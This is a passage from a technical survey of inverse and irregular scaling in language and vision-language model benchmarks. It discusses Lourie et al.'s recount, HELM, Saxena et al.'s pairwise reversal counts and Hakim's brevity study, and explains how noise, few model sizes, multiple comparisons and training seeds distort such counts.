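Lourie and colleagues also checked whether curves keep their shape when another team trains and tests the models. They used DataDecide, a project by Magnusson and colleagues that shares ten tasks with the original experiment. They took 200 saved models (checkpoints) in five sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on C4 so that both sets of results had the same horizontal axis.

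The 200 checkpoints come from 25 training runs, one for each combination of five model sizes and five training datasets. Each run has eight checkpoints, taken every 5,000 training steps up to 40,000. Checkpoints from one run share most of their training history, so a clean trend across them is weaker evidence than the same trend across 200 independently trained models would be.

The paper highlights three tasks whose curves differ between the two projects:

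| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Non-monotonic | Smooth |
| BoolQ | Rising trend | Trendless |
| MMLU | Rising trend | Rising trend, with different noise and shape |

BoolQ's trendless label has the simplest explanation. The DataDecide models are the group mentioned earlier whose losses are too similar for the trend to show, so the label reflects the choice of models more than the task.

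CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because several things changed at once. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and LLM Foundry's version of the task has fewer answer options. Test formats can also differ. In some, the model picks from labelled options, while others compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer's text. Lourie and colleagues don't separate these causes. DataDecide's narrower range of losses might also have cut off the part of the curve where the score turns, although the paper doesn't suggest this.

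One curve became smoother in the second project while another lost its trend, so the original experiment may not be biased towards irregular shapes. But if the category of at least two tasks in ten depends on who ran the test, the 39% reflects one experimental setup as much as the tasks themselves.

Other setups may give more regular curves. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a two-parameter formula fits task accuracy well in models of up to 17 billion parameters if the ratio of training tokens to model parameters stays fixed. Among the 104 models, that ratio ranges from 5 to 640. Models with the same loss tend to score alike, so plotting scores against loss should remove much of the effect of this variation. It is therefore unclear how many of the irregular curves the mix of ratios could explain.

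### The wrong answer key

SIQA, one of the 46 tasks, tests common sense about social situations. LLM Foundry's answer key for it listed wrong answers as correct. The developers fixed the error in version 0.5.0, but Gadre and colleagues had used version 0.4.0 for at least some of their experiments.

Such an error can produce inverse scaling by itself. Suppose a test has two options per item, as LLM Foundry's SIQA does, and the key is wrong on a share q of items, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. A model whose true accuracy is a will then get a measured score of

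a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a.

If q is more than one half, the score falls as the model improves. With 60% of the key wrong, raising a model's true accuracy from 60% to 80% would lower its measured score from 48% to 44%. With less than half of the key wrong, the score would still rise, but more slowly. Lourie and colleagues don't say what share of SIQA's key was wrong, so this example only illustrates how a clerical mistake can look like a failure of larger models.

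They say they left SIQA out of their analyses, except for one plot that includes it for completeness. But their totals of 18 and 28 add up to 46, the length of the original list with SIQA on it, so it's unclear whether SIQA still counts towards the headline figure. The effect is small either way. Without SIQA, the predictable share would be 40% if it had been counted as irregular and 38% if it had been counted as predictable. SIQA is also one of the ten tasks in the cross-check, which leaves nine with a sound answer key.

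### Why the BIG-bench tally looks different

Wei and colleagues found smooth scaling on 28% of BIG-bench tasks, 11 percentage points less than the predictable share here. With only 46 tasks in the recount, sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size. The categories also match only roughly:

| BIG-bench label | Tasks | Nearest category in the recount |
|---|---|---|
| Rises smoothly | 58 (28%) | Predictable, and perhaps some noisy tasks |
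| Emergent | 67 (32%) | Breakthrough |
| Flat, or unrelated to scale | 72 (34%) | Trendless, and perhaps some non-monotonic tasks |
| Worse with scale | 5 (2.4%) | Inverse |
| Unclassifiable | 8 (4%) | None |

Lourie and colleagues have a category for curves that change direction, which the BIG-bench tally lacked. They also separate noisy improvement from clean improvement, which is hard to do on a curve with three or eight points. Their definition of a breakthrough is stricter because it requires the score to level off after the jump. Of the 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks, 48 jumped only at the largest model in a family, so nobody could have seen whether the scores levelled off.

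The BIG-bench curves extend to 540 billion parameters, large enough for models to score above chance on many tasks. Stopping at 6.9 billion should make some of those tasks look trendless instead of emergent. This alone would not change the share of predictable tasks much, except where scores start to rise steadily only at larger sizes.

BIG-bench contributors looked for problems that models would fail. LLM Foundry's list mixes some of those problems with established tests, many of them easier, which probably raises the share of predictable tasks. A falling score also means different things in the two lists. Four of the five BIG-bench tasks with falling scores measure social bias. The recount includes BBQ, which also tests for social bias, but scores it by accuracy like any other multiple-choice test. Greater bias would lower that score only if it led to more wrong answers.

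Comparing the two labels for each of the 15 BIG-bench tasks on LLM Foundry's list would be one way to separate these explanations, because the tasks would be the same in both sets of labels. *Qa wikidata*, for example, rises smoothly in the BIG-bench tally and passed Gadre and colleagues' filter. Lourie and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

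## Comparing sizes within a model family: HELM and a 2026 vision-language study

Labeling a whole scaling curve requires deciding how much scatter still counts as a trend. Comparing two models from the same family on the same questions avoids that decision, because it only requires checking which one scores higher. A family with K sizes contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so three sizes give 3 pairs and eight sizes give 28. Each comparison is one pair of models on one task, and the prevalence of reversals is the share of comparisons in which the smaller model scores higher.

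A pairwise rate is simple, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the scores. The comparisons also overlap, because a large model that does badly on one task can lose to every smaller model in its family, and that one bad result is then counted several times.

### HELM's scenarios and model families

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched the HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) suite in 2022. Until then, developers had tested their models on different tasks, or on the same tasks under different conditions. The average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). HELM raised that share to 96.0%.

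HELM has 42 tasks, called "scenarios." Sixteen are core, mostly question answering, and the other 26 target particular skills or risks, such as reasoning or disinformation. The team measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on the core scenarios, though only accuracy matters for this comparison. It gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples, and ran each test three times with different examples.

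The 30 models belong to 16 families, but nine of those families have only one model. The other seven contain 24 pairs:

| Family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B | 6 |
| OpenAI's instruction-tuned models | Four, sizes undisclosed | 6 |
| Cohere | 410M, 6.1B, 13.1B, 52.4B | 6 |
| J1 (AI21 Labs) | 7.5B, 17B, 178B | 3 |
| OPT (Meta) | 66B, 175B | 1 |
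| TNLG v2 (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 6.7B, 530B | 1 |
| OpenAI's code models | 12B and one undisclosed | 1 |

### What HELM found about size and accuracy

Liang and colleagues report that accuracy consistently improves with size within a model family. Their main evidence is that win rate rises with size without exception within a family. A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with every other model, across the core scenarios, in which it is more accurate.

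A larger model can have a higher win rate than a smaller one in the same family and do worse on some scenarios. Suppose the smaller model beats 10 of the 29 other models on every core scenario, while the larger one beats 20 on twelve scenarios but only 5 on the remaining four. The larger model's win rate is 56% and the smaller one's is 34%, although the larger model did worse on a quarter of the scenarios.

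HELM's plots of size against accuracy also can't show whether larger models sometimes score lower, because each one shows the best accuracy achieved by any model up to a given size, which can't fall as size increases.

Across families, size predicted accuracy poorly on every scenario. The ten models with win rates clearly above one half all had at least 50 billion parameters. But YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from Yandex, won less than a quarter of its comparisons, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came third overall, just behind TNLG v2, which is ten times its size. Liang and colleagues credit training with human feedback for much of the smaller model's success. Because of differences like these, reversals are usually counted only within one family.

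HELM does not appear to have published a count of the shapes of its curves of score against model size. No such count is among the paper's 25 headline findings or in the result tables that Stanford NLP hosts, which cover scenarios and metrics. The paper does contain one hint of a reversal. On irregular word forms, part of a grammar test, two of the models that did best on the core scenarios were among the least accurate. Liang and colleagues suggest that these models may have overgeneralised grammatical rules, but they don't report whether either model scored lower than a smaller one from its own family.

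Later versions of HELM also had few model sizes to compare within each family. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), for example, lists three sizes of Llama 2 and two each of Falcon and Yi. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the project stopped adding official evaluations when it entered maintenance mode in June 2026, so any future count will probably have to come from people outside the project.

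### Counting disagreements between two models

Saxena and colleagues did publish a pairwise count, for 19 open models that read both images and text:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2, 4, 8, 30\*, 32, 235\* | 15 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 14, 30\*, 38, 241\* | 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 3 |
| Molmo 2 | 4, 8 | 1 |

\*Mixture-of-experts models. The 30-billion-parameter ones use only 3 billion parameters per token.

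Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The benchmarks sort their questions into categories, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles, and the study treats each category as a separate subtask.

For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. They then calculated a net flip count:

Net = (questions only the smaller model got right) − (questions only the larger model got right)

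On BLINK's jigsaw questions, the model has to choose the piece that completes a picture. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right and the 30-billion-parameter model wrong on 45 of the 150 questions, and the reverse was true on 9. The net count of 36 is 24% of the questions, which equals the smaller model's lead in accuracy (84% against 60%). Counting flips also gives the total number of disagreements, here 54, which can be used to judge how easily luck could have produced the gap.

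A comparison counts as a case of inverse scaling if the subtask has at least 20 questions and the net count is at least 5. This condition is much weaker than requiring a curve to fall throughout. Cases occur on 171 curves, each showing one family's scores on one subtask, and 87% of those curves change direction. Twenty of the 171 are Molmo 2 curves, which have only two points and so can't change direction. Nearly all the others therefore rise somewhere as well as fall.

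### How often the smaller model won

Saxena and colleagues found that the smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model led by that much in 5,000, about 13 times as many. In almost half of all comparisons, the two models were fewer than five questions apart. Counting leads of any size, the larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons.

The rate varied a lot between benchmarks:

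| Benchmark | What it tests | Cases | Comparisons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | Visual perception, often across several images | 95 | 658 | 14.4% |
| MMT-Bench | A broad mix of visual tasks | 87 | 1,504 | 5.8% |
| MME | Yes-or-no questions about pictures | 35 | 658 | 5.3% |
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 14 | 282 | 5.0% |
| MMMU | University subjects | 115 | 5,076 | 2.3% |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 9 | 611 | 1.5% |
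| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 3 | 235 | 1.3% |
| ScienceQA | School science | 17 | 1,410 | 1.2% |

MMMU has so many subjects that it supplies nearly half of the comparisons and lowers the overall rate. A plain average of the eight rates would be 4.6%. Leaving out BLINK would give 2.9%.

The families differ less, with rates of 3.3% for InternVL3.5, 3.7% for Qwen3-VL and 3.9% for Gemma 3. Molmo 2's rate is 9.0%, but that comes from one pair of models and may only mean that its 8-billion-parameter model was disappointing.

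The prevalence depends even more on the choice of denominator than on the choice of benchmark. Of the 222 subtasks with enough questions, 115 (52%) have at least one case in at least one family. The four families give 888 curves, of which 171 (19%) contain a case. In the same data, 3.6% of comparisons are cases.

Reversals are rarer in whole-benchmark scores. The study's accuracy tables cover nine sets of questions, because MMMU has two. Counting every pair in which the smaller model has the higher overall accuracy, however slightly, gives:

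| Family | Comparisons | Falls | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 15 × 9 = 135 | 3 | BLINK (3) |
| InternVL3.5 | 28 × 9 = 252 | 7 | MMT-Bench (2), MME (2), BLINK, ScienceQA, MMMU's smaller set |
| Gemma 3 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 0 | |
| Molmo 2 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 2 | BLINK, MMBench |
| **Total** | **423** | **12 (2.8%)** | |

Six of the twelve falls are smaller than one percentage point. By the same lenient rule, the smaller model matched or beat the larger one in about a quarter of subtask comparisons. Averaging over a whole benchmark removes much of the noise, but it also lets gains in one skill hide losses in another.

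### Reversals by size gap

If reversals came from size itself, one might expect them to be most common between models of very different sizes. The opposite happened:

| Pairs compared | Cases | Comparisons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sizes in a family | 197 | 3,330 | 5.9% |
| All pairs | 375 | 10,434 | 3.6% |
| Larger model has at least twice the total parameters | 326 | 9,768 | 3.3% |
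| Larger model uses at least twice the parameters per token | 239 | 8,214 | 2.9% |
| Smallest against largest, in three families | 9 | 666 | 1.4% |

(The denominator for neighbouring sizes comes from multiplying the 15 neighbouring pairs by the 222 subtasks.)

The last row leaves out Molmo 2, which has only two models, one twice the size of the other. Including it would raise the rate to 3.3% (29 of 888). The other three families span much wider size ranges. Gemma 3 has five of the nine cases and Qwen3-VL has four. InternVL3.5 has none, even though its largest model is about 240 times the size of its smallest.

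Clear losses on a subtask are rare when a developer moves from the smallest model in a family to the largest, and about four times as common when the developer moves up one size. However, comparing only the smallest and largest models misses any score that dips at a middle size and then recovers.

Mixture-of-experts models account for some of the most striking cases, but they don't explain the overall rate. Excluding them leaves 193 cases in 5,550 comparisons, or 3.5%. The mixture-of-experts cases are concentrated in pairs where the nominally larger model uses few parameters per token. For example, the 30-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 uses fewer per token than the 4-billion-parameter version, so it is debatable which of the two is larger.

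In 104 of the 375 cases, the two models also have different components for processing images. These differences don't always favour the smaller model. In all 50 such cases from InternVL3.5, the larger model scored lower even though its image component was roughly twenty times as big.

### How many cases could be luck

Suppose two equally good models disagree on ten questions. Each disagreement then works like a coin toss. A split of seven to three gives a net count of only 4, so the smaller model needs to win at least eight of the ten. The probability of that is

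(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

The probability rises to 13% with 20 disagreements and to 24% with 50, because the random swings grow while the threshold stays at five. In one of the published cases, two InternVL3.5 models answered 334 questions about music. Only the smaller model was right on 63 of them, and only the larger was right on 58. If the two models were equally good, chance would give the smaller one a lead of at least five in more than a third of such comparisons.

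In most pairs the larger model is better, so the smaller one should win by luck less often than these figures suggest. The calculation shows only that passing the threshold is weak evidence on its own.

Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran McNemar's exact test on each case. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as heavily in the smaller model's favour. For the jigsaw example, which split 45 to 9, the probability is less than one in a million. Of the 375 cases, 133 (35.5%) had a probability below 0.05. No comparison below the threshold of five can have a probability that low, so 133 is also the total for all 10,434 comparisons. If the two models in every pair had been equally good, chance could have produced up to about 520 such results.

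To allow for the many tests, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at or below 5%. Correcting over the 375 cases leaves 54 significant, but that count is too generous because the researchers had already picked those cases for their large net counts. Correcting over all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16, or about 0.15%. By the same test, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

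So strong evidence of a reversal is very rare in this study, but the real number of reversals may be higher than 16. Many subtasks have fewer than 100 questions, too few for a modest drop to remain statistically significant after such a strict correction.

Cases also fall on the same subtasks in different families more often than chance would predict. In the published lists, cases occur on 76 subtasks for InternVL3.5, 54 for Qwen3-VL, 21 for Gemma 3 and 20 for Molmo 2. If each family's cases were scattered at random over the 222 subtasks, only about four subtasks would have cases in three or more families. Thirteen do, including BLINK's multi-view reasoning, which has cases in all four. Some of the excess may come from subtasks with many questions, where any family passes a fixed threshold more easily. Still, the overlap suggests that a few visual skills do get worse at some point in several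 families.

MMMU has two separate sets of questions on the same subjects, so results from one can be checked against the other. On the smaller set's 29 questions about mechanics of materials, the accuracy of InternVL3.5 fell from 62.1% at 38 billion parameters to 27.6% at 241 billion. The larger set has 364 questions on this subject, and no InternVL3.5 pair is among its cases of a larger model scoring lower. On music, a drop between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models appeared in both sets, but it shrank from 22.9 points on 35 questions to 3.3 points on 334. Large gaps on small subtasks are evidently a poor guide to how much worse the larger model is.

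### What the smaller models got right

A bad answer key, like the one for SIQA, could also produce a reversal. Saxena and colleagues sampled 1,300 flips and had GPT-5.4 judge them. It classified 97.4% as real errors by the larger model. Three of the researchers then labelled 127 of these flips and, by majority vote, judged 84.3% to be real errors. The researchers treat 84% as a minimum because they deliberately included a high share of flips that a model had flagged as dubious.

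This check rules out faulty questions as the main cause of the flips, but it can't show that a lead for the smaller model is more than luck, because even a much better model makes some real errors that a worse one happens to avoid.

In some of the biggest cases, the smaller model hadn't learned the skill either. BLINK's forensic detection questions ask which of four images is a real photograph, so guessing would score 25%. In a repeat run, the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 23.5% and the 30-billion-parameter one scored 2.3%. On multi-view reasoning, where guessing between the two options would score 50%, the 2- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models both scored 51.9% and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 24.1%. The scores do reverse, and the larger models' answers clearly follow some misleading pattern, but a user who switched to the smaller model would get little better than guesses.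 In the jigsaw case, by contrast, the smaller Qwen3-VL model scored about 80%, where guessing would score 50%.

Saxena and colleagues re-ran six of the strongest cases on different hardware, keeping the original prompts, and the net counts changed by up to 11, more than twice the threshold for a case. All six leads remained, both in these runs and when the researchers changed the order of the answer options. Leads of five or six questions might not hold up in a repeat run.

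In the main test, the models had to answer immediately. When the researchers instead asked both models to reason step by step first, only 96 of the 375 cases (25.6%) still met the threshold. In 101 cases, the larger model now led by at least five. The median net count fell from 8 to 0.

| Benchmark | Cases before | Cases that remained |
|---|---|---|
| MME | 35 | 17 (48.6%) |
| BLINK | 95 | 40 (42.1%) |
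| MMT-Bench | 87 | 22 (25.3%) |
| MMMU, larger set | 105 | 8 (7.6%) |

These differences might arise because reasoning in steps helps more with university problems than with seeing what is in a picture. Saxena and colleagues mention this explanation but did not test it. Some of the decline came from the smaller models, which lost 3.9 points on average while the larger ones gained 5.2. Some of it would probably have happened under any new prompt, because the researchers had selected comparisons in which the smaller model did unusually well, partly through luck that would not recur in a second test.

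### Single problems that favour small models

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) made a still finer comparison, problem by problem, testing 31 language models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of these problems (7.7%), the share of models that answered correctly was higher among small models (up to 10 billion parameters) than among large ones (at least 70 billion).

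| Benchmark | Problems favouring small models | Problems tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 34 | 300 | 11.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 300 | 9.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 300 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 300 | 4.3% |
| MMLU science subjects | 11 | 285 | 3.9% |

This rate isn't comparable with the 3.6% for vision-language models, because a single problem is a much smaller unit than a subtask and any positive gap counts. The two groups also mix models from different families, so a gap may reflect training data or design as well as size.

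Hakim reports that small models led by an average of 28.4 percentage points on the 115 problems. That figure is misleading because Hakim chose the problems for having a positive gap and then measured the gap on the same answers. Selecting problems this way produces a large average even when there is no real difference between the models.

For example, suppose 15 small models and 5 large ones each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem. By luck alone, the small models will do better on about 45% of problems, by an average of about 23 percentage points. A researcher who kept only those problems would wrongly report that small models have a big advantage.

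The selection rule guarantees that all 115 gaps are positive, so their being positive isn't the sign of a systematic effect that Hakim takes it to be. The rule also distorts the reported effect size (a Cohen's d of 1.34, conventionally very large). The 7.7% is less distorted because it counts all the problems with a positive gap, but it still includes an unknown number on which large models are just as good as small ones and scored lower by chance.

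A follow-up experiment on the same 115 problems doesn't remove the bias. Hakim gave the problems to three small and four large models, although two of the "large" ones had only 32 and 67 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. When told to answer briefly, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, which cut the gap from 44.2 to 14.8 points. Hakim concludes that large models fail on these problems because they write too much.

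Long answers may well be part of the cause. But the selection favoured problems on which large models had done badly and small ones well, so almost any change of prompt would probably narrow the gap. Running the short-answer prompt on all 1,485 problems would show how much of the gain is specific to these 115. Checking the size of the original gap requires a different test, which would use half of the models to choose the problems and the other half to measure the gap.

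## How noise and few model sizes distort the counts

A smaller model can outscore a larger one by luck, because the questions happened to suit it or the larger model's training turned out badly. Testing only a few sizes makes these chance results harder to spot and can hide real drops in score. Researchers can calculate the size of some of these errors with standard formulas, and several teams have measured others by training the same model repeatedly.

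### The error in a score

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains n of them. The model's score on the benchmark will typically miss p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula for a score's standard error by treating the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of unseen questions. For a model near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 items and 1.6 points with 1,000.

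A comparison of two models contains both of their errors. If the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²),

or about 7.1 points with 100 items and 2.2 points with 1,000. Now suppose the larger model is truly 3 points better. The measured difference varies around +3 in roughly a bell curve, and the share of that curve below zero is the chance that the gain appears as a loss. With 100 items, zero is 3 / 7.1 = 0.42 standard errors below the true gain, which gives a chance of about 34%. With 1,000 items it is 1.34 standard errors below, and the chance is about 9%.

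In practice the two models usually answer the same items. A hard set of questions then lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance term measures how much the models succeed and fail on the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the left-hand side for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks it was close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's answers. Near 50% accuracy, two similar models therefore disagree on about a quarter of the items, compared with half if their answers were unrelated. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points and the chance of a false loss falls to 27%. With 1,000 items, they fall to 1.6 points and 3%.

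Rerunning the same test reveals only part of this error. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A model that always repeats its answers has no prediction noise and gets the same score every time it takes a fixed test, but another equally good set of questions could still reverse its ranking against a second model. Data noise therefore matters when judging whether the underlying ability fell, but not whether the score on one particular test did.

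The formulas also assume that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. For one model on DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for this, compared with 0.44 without. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Other neglected sources of error may matter too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

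### False dips along a curve

A curve with five sizes has four steps, and each step is another opportunity for a false loss. Suppose five models truly score 44%, 47%, 50%, 53% and 56%, so that every step is a gain of 3 points. Treating the errors as bell-shaped gives these chances of seeing a loss:

| Items | Noise assumed | One step | At least one of four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Different questions for each model | 34% | 90% |
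| 100 | Same questions, Wang's rule | 27% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Different questions for each model | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Same questions, Wang's rule | 3% | 11% |

The last column accounts for the dependence between neighbouring steps, which share a model. If the third model scores too high by chance, the step up to it looks too large and the next step looks too small. The errors in neighbouring steps therefore have a correlation of −0.5, while the errors in steps that share no model are independent. Ignoring this dependence would give 80% instead of 90% in the first row.

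A rule that calls a curve non-monotonic whenever any score drops would thus give that label to most 100-item tasks, even if every model were better than the next smaller one. There would be fewer false dips if true performance rose more steeply. Readers who judge curves by eye, as Lourie and colleagues did, can ignore small dips, but they must decide where to set the cutoff.

### Random order on flat tasks

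On a truly flat task, noise alone determines the order of the scores. With k sizes there are k! possible orders (k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1), all equally likely if the models' errors are alike and no scores tie. Only one order falls at every step, so the chance of a false inverse curve is 1/k!. One other order rises at every step, and the rest change direction at least once.

| Sizes tested | Chance that scores only fall | Chance of at least one turn |
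|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 92% |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 98% |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | Over 99.9% |

The BIG-bench tally has 45 flat tasks, and the PaLM family has three sizes. If the three scores on each flat task were pure noise, their six possible orders would be equally likely. Labelling the tasks by order alone would then produce, on average, 45 / 6 = 7.5 false inverse curves, 7.5 curves that rise throughout, 15 U-shaped curves and 15 inverted Us. The 7.5 false inverse curves exceed the five tasks on which Wei and colleagues judged that performance gets worse with scale. Wei and colleagues largely avoided this error because they labelled flat tasks separately and also had the longer GPT-3 and LaMDA curves.

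When models are guessing, their scores come out in random order whether a benchmark has 100 items or 10,000. Adding items only makes the false drops much smaller. A curve should therefore count as inverse only if its drop exceeds a minimum size or passes a significance test.

Testing more model sizes makes a false inverse curve very unlikely, but it makes a false turn almost certain unless the labeling rule ignores small changes in score. A study with many sizes could therefore report more non-monotonic tasks than a study with few, even if both tested the same flat tasks.

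### Turns that three sizes can't show

Testing few model sizes can also hide reversals in the scores. Three scores have only two steps between them, so they can show at most one reversal, and k scores can show at most k − 2. Scores on the easy MMLU items that Wu and Lo studied rose, fell and rose again, a pattern that takes at least four sizes to detect.

A dip in scores between two tested model sizes goes undetected. PaLM's sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters are roughly eight- and ninefold apart. Suppose a dip covers a threefold range of sizes, such as 100 to 300 billion parameters, and is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic axis. The chance that it includes a tested size is its width on that axis divided by the width of the gap between tested sizes. For the upper gap, this is log 3 / log 8.7, or about 51%, so the PaLM family would miss such a dip about half the time.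 When a tested size did fall within the dip, the only evidence would be a single low score, which a bad training run could also produce.

These two errors don't reliably cancel. False dips are most common on short, hard tests, where scores stay near chance. Missed dips depend on how far apart the model sizes are and affect long tests just as much, so a count from three sizes could be too high for one suite and too low for another.

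### Many comparisons at once

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 pairs of equally good models will show a significant gap by chance.

For m tests and a 5% limit on the expected share of false alarms, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
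2. Compare the smallest with 1/m × 5%, the next with 2/m × 5%, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and keep it and all the smaller ones.

Suppose a study tests ten possible reversals. The six smallest p-values are below, and the other four are all above 0.20.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
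| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

All six would count as significant without the correction. The correction keeps four, including the third, which misses its own threshold but ranks ahead of one that passes. The stricter Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It requires each p-value to be below 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 and would keep only two.

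The correction cut Saxena and colleagues' count of significant reversals from 133 to 16. It also affects ordinary rankings. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction.

A corrected count misses small but real falls on short tests. The raw count includes too many falls when larger models are usually better, because chance then turns more true gains into apparent losses than true losses into apparent gains. Running the same comparison where no true difference exists gives researchers a useful reference point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with two samples from one model. For scaling curves, two training runs of the same size would serve the same purpose.

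### Training the same model twice

Training starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, and adding more test questions doesn't remove that difference.

The effect can be large when a skill is hard to learn. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answers written backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the models' width and depth separately and used 200 seeds at each size. The smallest models all failed the longer test. From a certain size upwards, the runs split into a cluster that had largely learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew further, more runs were in the successful cluster.

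The most common score therefore jumped at one size, although the average rose more gradually. An invented example shows how a single run per size can mislead. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed ones 5%:

| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 12.5% |
| Second | 30% | 27.5% |
| Third | 60% | 50% |
| Largest | 90% | 72.5% |

The average score rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model per size sees only scores of 5% or 80%. The curve has a 71% chance of starting at 5%, then jumping to 80% and staying there, which looks like a clear case of emergence. It has a 25% chance of dropping 75 points at least once, because a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Using a test with a million items would not prevent either result.

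Luck explains only part of the sudden improvement in the experiment. Models with one or two layers never succeeded at the addition task, while some with three did, so the skill became learnable at a definite depth. But it took more layers for most runs to succeed, so someone with a single run per size could easily put the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues also found a real reversal in average accuracy. On their counting task, widening a four-layer model first lowered the average and then raised it, producing a U-shaped curve. Among the runs that scored at least 50%, however, average accuracy kept improving with width. The overall average fell because, over part of the range, a smaller share of the larger models' runs succeeded. A developer who trained several models and kept the best might never notice.

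The contrast was even starker in a grammar experiment in the same paper. Models had to turn statements into questions after training on examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. With three layers, scores over 80 seeds clustered around 70%. With six, most models scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. Comparing a single run at each depth could therefore wrongly suggest that doubling the depth destroys the ability.

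These are small models on artificial tasks, and ordinary benchmarks seem steadier. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Larger models consistently did better on tasks where any model beat chance. On four other tasks, including the harder part of the ARC science test, all sizes stayed at chance, so the flat scores were not due to one unlucky run. Only two of the 50 runs had accuracy unusually far from others of the same size, and both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked suddenly during training.

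But those two runs were a fifth of the runs at the largest size, where a fluke would distort an extrapolation most. Runs with similar scores also gave many different answers, and agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Comparisons of single problems, like Hakim's, are therefore especially sensitive to differences between training runs.

### How much real benchmarks vary

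Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial values. The table compares the spread between these runs with the sampling error, here the published 95% margin divided by 1.96:

| Benchmark | Items | Average score | Sampling standard error | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
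| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC, harder part | 1,165 | 39.7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.4% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Madaan and colleagues note that the spread between runs is generally well below the 95% margin, but that margin is almost two standard errors wide, which makes the spread look somewhat small. The spread exceeds one standard error on five of their 14 tests, including MMLU and Natural Questions. The models scored close to chance on MMLU, so the spread measured there may not apply to models that can do the test.

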